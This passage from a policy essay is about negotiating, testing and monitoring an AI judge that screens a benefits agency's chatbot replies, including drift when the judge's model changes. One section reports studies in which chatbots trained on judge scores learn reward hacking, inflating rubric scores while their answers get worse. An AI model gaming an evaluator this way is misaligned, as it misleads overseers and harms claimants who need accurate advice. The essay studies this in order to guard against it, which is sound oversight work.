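Anyone who thinks that a family losing a month of food assistance is more than five times as bad as a few days' delay should choose 0.8. Claimants can make that comparison at least as well as the expert, whose job is to supply the table.

Experts may also welcome a technical answer that spares them a moral choice. For years the kidney allocation rules favored patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Tissue proteins are partly correlated with race, and most donors were white, so this tended to disadvantage Black patients, who had about three times the rate of kidney failure. A perfect match greatly improves a transplant's prospects, but the evidence that partial matches help is much less clear. Robinson suggests that some doctors gave matching more importance than it deserved because it saved them from deciding openly who should come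 first. Many of the physicians who pressed to reduce the role of matching were African American.

In a more recent example, from seabed mining, a presentation by MIT (2022) suggested that "fair" mining payments should meet revenue targets, stay within the norms of mining on land, and neither favour seabed mining over land mining nor disadvantage it. This definition is reasonable, but a country that thinks seabed mining does more environmental damage might well want to disadvantage it. The Ocean Foundation reports that, at one round of talks, many of those who heard experts present financial models saw little use in discussing the models before agreeing on the general rules.

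The benefits group could have the same problem. If some claimants object to any machine deciding which replies get a human check, showing that the machine is very accurate doesn't address their objection. *The computer as mediator* similarly concludes that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values clash.

### Who chooses the cases, and who pays?

A shared test can still favour whoever chooses its cases. Say the judge makes 8 mistakes on the 120 contributed replies, or 6.7%. If 6 of those mistakes are among the 24 replies that claimants contributed, the judge's error rate is 25% on their cases and about 2% on everyone else's. The expert should therefore report the results by contributor. Because the cases were hand-picked, the 25% isn't an estimate of the judge's usual error rate, but it does show the group which cases to examine.

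Contributors could also submit pairs of replies that differ in one detail, a method that has exposed odd results in a medical model. During its first three years, a model used to allocate livers in the UK rarely gave them to patients with cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* reports that when researchers added cancer to simulated patients with liver disease, the model's predictions moved in a direction that made little medical sense.

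Cases and assumptions need outside scrutiny even when the experts are good. In *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars*, Thaler (2024) recalls being puzzled by some of the manganese prices in a more recent seabed model. Experts can also lack access, as claimants do. In a comparison of several countries' mining models published by the International Seabed Authority (2022), the analysts couldn't open a Chinese model, so its owners filled in a data template and answered questions. Before agreeing to rely on the results, the benefits group should make sure its expert can run the judge.

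Mostashari advises against letting one side of a conflict fund joint fact-finding, because people may then doubt that the process is impartial. That advice is hard to follow when only one side has any money. MIT's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) compares ways of charging mining companies, and the International Seabed Authority, which would receive the payments, contracted MIT to do the work. A mining company or a poor country might reasonably want to know this, though it doesn't show that the analysis is biased.

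If the benefits group refused money from the agency and the vendor, it would probably have no test. The *Short Guide* allows a convener to pay for a facilitator whose contract is with the whole group. The same could apply to the expert. The agency could put the full fee into an account before the test begins, and the group's executive committee could release it when the expert delivers a report, whatever the report concludes. The expert should also say whether they hope to work for the vendor later, since that hope could influence them more than this fee.

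### Which expert should a lay person trust?

Claimants' representatives may still have to choose between experts who disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that someone who can't assess the experts' claims directly should consider how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications and reputation each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

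Some of these clues are weak for AI judges. The vendor's engineer may argue fluently because they explain the product every week, and few established qualifications exist for testing judges. Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, has argued that ordinary people can use public information to assess scientists' expertise, honesty and agreement. That is more plausible for climate change, where people can look up what most scientists think, than for one vendor's judge, which only a handful of people may have tested.

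Counting the experts on each side can also mislead. Goldman argued that people who would repeat a leader's opinion whether or not it was true add no evidence of their own. David Coady replied in 2006 that followers may still add some evidence if they are good at choosing whom to follow. On either view, ten testers who all used the vendor's cases shouldn't count as ten separate confirmations.

Track records are the most promising of Goldman's clues here. Most people may be unable to follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. The benefits group could create a short track record in an afternoon. The neutral would run the judge in private, pick 25 replies that it passed and 25 that it failed, and ask each candidate expert to study the judge's instructions and predict the verdicts. Someone guessing would get about 25 right. A candidate who got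 45 right would have shown that they understood the judge, and claimants could check this for themselves.

An expert who predicts well may still be dishonest, so the claimants' representatives could also hide ten replies with obvious faults among the test cases. If the judge passed six of them and the expert's report mentioned only two, the representatives would have good reason to ask why.

### A shared expert or one for each side?

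A shared expert saves money and gives everyone the same results to discuss. But that expert works for the whole group and mainly answers questions the group has agreed to ask. Claimants also need someone who can suggest questions nobody else has thought of, explain the results as often as needed, and tell them privately whether a proposed compromise is bad. A shared expert can't give one side bargaining advice without losing the others' trust.

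The United States has long paid for advisers of this kind at toxic waste sites. A 1986 law on Superfund, the federal clean-up programme, lets the EPA give a local community group a Technical Assistance Grant, initially of up to $50,000. The group uses it to hire an independent adviser, who interprets test results and clean-up plans and helps residents comment on them. The group normally has to contribute 20% of the cost, though the EPA can waive this requirement. It can't spend the grant on lawsuits or new sampling of the site.

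The ban on sampling would be a serious drawback for the benefits group. An adviser working under that rule could explain the vendor's test report to claimants but couldn't run any new replies through the judge. If the vendor had never tested replies that leave out how to apply, the adviser might notice the omission but couldn't run the missing test.

Giving every party its own expert and tests would fill such gaps, but it could bring back adversary science, and the vendor could afford many more tests than claimants. Nyhart and Dauer describe a procedure that avoids much of these problems. They developed it for companies that had to divide liability for harm from toxic substances. A neutral science adviser talks in confidence to each company's scientists, then reports on what they know, what they don't know, what they dispute, and what they could still find out with the time and money available.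 The companies receive the report as their negotiations begin.

That procedure assumes that every party has scientists. The agency and the vendor do, but claimants don't. The agency could give the claimants a grant to pay for a scientific adviser. The adviser would propose cases, comment on the shared expert's plan and explain the results, while the shared expert would run all the tests. To dispute a result, the adviser would have to name a further test that could show who was right. The claimants' representatives should choose the adviser and be able to dismiss them, even though the agency pays.

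## Does the agreement hold once the judge is in use?

*A Short Guide to Consensus Building* recommends that representatives send a near-final draft to the people they speak for, early enough for those people to suggest improvements, and then sign the finished version in their own names. By signing, each representative promises to do everything possible to help carry out the agreement. The agreement should also provide for monitoring and for reopening the talks if someone breaks a commitment.

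These steps work well when anyone can see a breach, as when a developer agrees to build four storeys and the neighbours can count them. But an AI judge can change after everyone has signed, even if its criteria stay the same. The vendor may switch to a new model or edit the instructions. Claimants may start asking questions that nobody tested, or the chatbot may learn to satisfy the wording of the criteria without helping anyone.

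The representatives therefore need to ratify more than the text. The draft that goes to the claimants' union could include thirty replies with the judge's verdicts, which members can assess without training. The signed version could name the model, instructions, weights and pass mark, and include the judge's verdicts on a larger set of agreed cases, so any later change would depart from what people had signed.

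### Sixty changed decisions

Suppose the benefits agency's judge passes 900 of 1,000 replies. The vendor replaces the model and runs the new judge on the same replies.

| | New judge passes | New judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge passed | 870 | 30 |
| Old judge failed | 30 | 70 |

The agency correctly publishes a pass rate of 90% both before and after the change, but 60 decisions differ. Thirty replies that used to go straight to claimants now wait for staff. Another 30, which are 30% of the replies the old judge held back, now go to claimants without staff review.

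Claimants would have no way to notice, because in daily use each reply gets one verdict from whichever judge is running, and nobody sees what the other judge would have decided. The vendor can find out in minutes by rerunning old replies. A neutral could do the same with 50 random old replies, which would have about a 95% chance of including at least one changed verdict.

The neutral should also run the old judge twice, because some verdicts change by chance even when the judge doesn't. People then have to read the 60 changed cases, since the new judge may be right about all of them. At two minutes each, that would take two hours.

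### How much do new models change verdicts?

Real changes can be much larger. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) than with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On 60 papers, it was 53 points lower with Gemini 4 Hydrogen than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running the same model twice on a smaller sample changed whether a paper was rated acceptable in at most five of 24 cases.

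Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of that smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, while 31% of the human reviews were favourable. Neither version was close to the human standard, but the newer model's strictness wasn't arbitrary. Its reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older model. Another model checked a sample of the weaknesses Opus 5.5 listed and found that the paper's text supported 83% of them.

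A drop of 50 points would be obvious from the published pass rate, but changes that cancel out are harder to see. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found a case that resembles the agency's when they had successive versions of three open models score research proposals. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the average score on the main pool barely moved, but 39% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, 35 percentage points more than when the same version scored everything twice. Gemma 4 gave lower scores to weak proposals and higher scores to strong ones. It was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so many of the changes may have been improvements.

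Another of the three models, Mistral-Small 3.2, got much worse. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a different and relevant explanation for each. A claimant who read only the explanations would have thought the judge was working normally.

Newer judges aren't reliably stricter, either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured five version changes on essays from a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000. Three made the judge harsher and two made it more lenient, with shifts of 19 to 133 points. An agency also can't assume that an upgrade is more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and a series of MiniMax releases. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next brought a robust gain in accuracy.

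These judges were mostly rating general quality. A rubric of concrete yes-or-no checks would probably drift less, since the three Claude models that Asgari and colleagues tested nearly agreed when they used one. But they compared models of different sizes, so the agency should still test each new version.

### Edited instructions and new kinds of cases

Even instructions unrelated to the criteria can change a judge's ratings. Guo ran Claude through software with its own standing instructions, then replaced those with a single line. Opus 4.6's acceptance rate fell from 82% to 57%, while Opus 5.5 gave all 24 papers the same rating as before. An edit that doesn't affect one model's ratings may therefore affect those of the next model used.

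If the agency's pass rate falls, the agency needs to know whether the chatbot has got worse or the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) separates the two by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Because the items never change, only a change in the judge can shift the scores. In Li's tests, this method detected a silent switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, the method correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

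But a fixed set of cases can't show how the judge handles new kinds of cases. Suppose the government changes the work rules for students in March. The judge keeps passing replies that explain the old rules, but it still gives the agreed verdict on every agreed case because none of them mentions the new rules. The group could keep all the old cases and add twenty recent replies every three months, with claimants and caseworkers choosing some of them.

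The monitor should also track each topic separately. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell slightly on a single topic. A monitor that tracked each topic detected the drop, but one that pooled all the topics did not detect it at any tested budget.

### When the chatbot learns from the judge

The vendor supplies both the chatbot and the judge, so it might use the judge's scores to train the chatbot. The pass rate would then rise even if the replies got worse, and rerunning the agreed cases wouldn't reveal the problem because the judge would be the same.

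In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether a reply got the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its replies also became four times as long. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care.

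The researchers mainly blame the practice of adding up points, which lets a reply make up for missing something vital by satisfying easier criteria. When they sorted the criteria into sets, without rewording them, and gave a reply a set's points only if it met every criterion in the set, they recovered about a third of the loss. The benefits group could similarly require a working way to apply in every reply that needs one, however many points the reply earns elsewhere. Training doesn't always do such damage, and the judges preferred the trained model's replies in writing and general dialogue.

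A more accurate judge helps, but may not be enough. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a medical chatbot with a judge that agreed with a panel of leading models 92% of the time. The panel preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original chatbot on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained chatbot's replies were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. In the rubrics the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to including something and only 8.6% to avoiding faults. A benefits rubric that lists deadlines, documents and appeals could easily have the same imbalance.

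Both studies show that a rising pass rate is poor evidence of better replies when the same judge has guided the training. But the trained models were fairly small and AI judges assessed the results, so the studies don't show how a leading chatbot would change or what patients would think of it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests a way to watch for this. It regularly scored a model's replies with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant gap between the two scores could mean that one judge is more lenient, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to suit the training judge. In place of the second judge, the agency could ask ten claimants each month to read thirty replies that its judge recently passed, without seeing the criteria, and say whether they would know what to do next. If the pass rate rose while claimants said yes less often, the group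 would have good reason to meet again.

### Can disagreement between judges raise the alarm?

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, May 2026) proposes using several AI judges and having a person decide any case where their scores differ by more than a set amount. Dussert's system, GovLLM, monitors whether AI outputs comply with rules such as the European Union's AI Act. In one example, one judge gave a reply 0 and another gave it 1. An average of 0.5 would have hidden a disagreement that a person should review.

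This suits consensus building because it gives doubtful cases back to people instead of letting a majority of models settle them. But Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement picks out the right cases in live use. The experiments used four small models and 49 labelled cases. The models matched between 51.5% and 69.1% of the labels, averaged over three orderings of the questions. Dussert estimates a margin of error of around 30 points for any single criterion.

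Judges can also make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. An alarm triggered by disagreement would not have gone off when they all made the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that judges from different companies made the same errors.

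Another problem for the benefits group is that its members can disagree about a criterion when the models agree. If every judge read "discourage" narrowly, the alarm would never send staff the 80 replies that leave out how to apply.

Disagreement would be more informative when the vendor changes models. The agency could run the old and new judges side by side for two weeks and send staff every reply that either judge fails. In the example above, staff would check 130 replies in every 1,000 instead of 100. They would see all 60 changed decisions before any of those replies went out. They should also read a random sample of the 870 replies that both judges pass, in case both judges are wrong.

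### Terms that let everyone notice

The agreement could attach the verdicts on 300 agreed cases and include terms like these. The figures are only a starting point for negotiation.

| What happens | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| The vendor plans to change the model or instructions | Give 30 days' notice and have the neutral rerun the agreed cases |
| Up to 6 of the 300 verdicts differ from the signed ones | Publish the changed verdicts, then let the new judge start |
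| More than 6 differ, or more than 2 for any affected group | Keep the old judge until the executive committee has read the changed cases |
| Anyone wants to change the criteria, weights, pass mark or these limits | Ask the full group and its constituents to agree again |
| In a monthly sample, people reject more than 5% of the passed replies for any group | Reconvene the group and have staff check that group's replies meanwhile |

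If the 300 cases were a random sample of the agency's replies, the change that altered 60 verdicts in 1,000 would alter about 18 verdicts in the sample, which is three times the limit. The group should first check how many verdicts change when the same judge runs twice, and raise the limit if random variation alone often changes that many.

A much smaller set could miss important changes. Sunkavalli calculated that rescoring 20 essays would usually detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays. When Zhang and Yang tested the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of 48 specially chosen proposals crossed the pass line, compared with 33% of a larger pool.

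Each affected group has its own limits because an overall rate can hide a change for one group, as with the Spanish replies. If 150 of the 1,000 replies go to students, their pass rate could rise from 80% to 97% while everyone else's fell from 92% to 89%, and the overall rate would stay at 90%. The higher pass rate would not help students if the 25 extra passing replies told them not to bother applying.

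Triggers also must not go off because of chance variation. Li found that a common method of continuous monitoring raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Twenty busy people would soon stop attending if they had to meet after every alarm. Scheduled tests would cause fewer false alarms, and statistical methods such as Li's can control the false alarm rate however often someone checks.

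The *Short Guide* says that an agreement should explain how to start its dispute resolution procedures. If members needed test results to reopen the talks, only those with access to the judge could easily reopen them. The members representing any major interest should therefore be able to call a meeting by producing, say, three replies that the judge passed but they think should have failed. Claimants can collect such replies from letters and phone calls. The neutral would then test the judge on similar replies to see whether the three were isolated mistakes.

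The agency may be unable to go back to the old judge while a dispute lasts. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, for example, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4. The agency could avoid this by choosing a model it can download and keep. Otherwise it would have to rely on staff, which would delay claimants and raise costs. It could limit both effects by sending staff only the disputed kind of reply, such as the 150 to students, and using the judge for the rest. Human review is also better when the dispute is about new rules, since the old judge would have no more information about them than the new one.

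### How often should people have to agree again?

By Guo's count, Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. A vendor that started with the first and adopted each later one would have changed its judge four times in about seven months. If every change required six weeks of consultation, the group would have spent 24 of roughly 30 weeks consulting. The two claimants' representatives would probably start approving changes without reading them, and their consent would mean very little.

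The vendor could avoid this by keeping one model for years. The original consent would last longer, but claimants would miss out on improvements like Gemma 4's, and new kinds of cases would still come up. Letting the vendor upgrade freely is easier for everyone until something goes wrong. But by September, without being asked, claimants could be subject to a judge that behaves quite differently from the one their representatives approved in February.

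Limits on changed verdicts are a reasonable compromise, since they save the full process for changes that matter. But a vendor could make five upgrades that each altered a different 2% of the verdicts, for a total change of 10%. The neutral should therefore compare each new judge with the verdicts that people signed, not with those of the previous version.

Even this could miss changes in cases outside the agreed set, so the agency's permission to use the judge should expire after a year unless every major interest renews it. The agency would then have to show claimants that the judge still works, instead of claimants having to prove that it has changed. Claimants would have a reason not to refuse lightly, because if the permission lapsed, staff would have to go back to reading every reply and answers would take longer.
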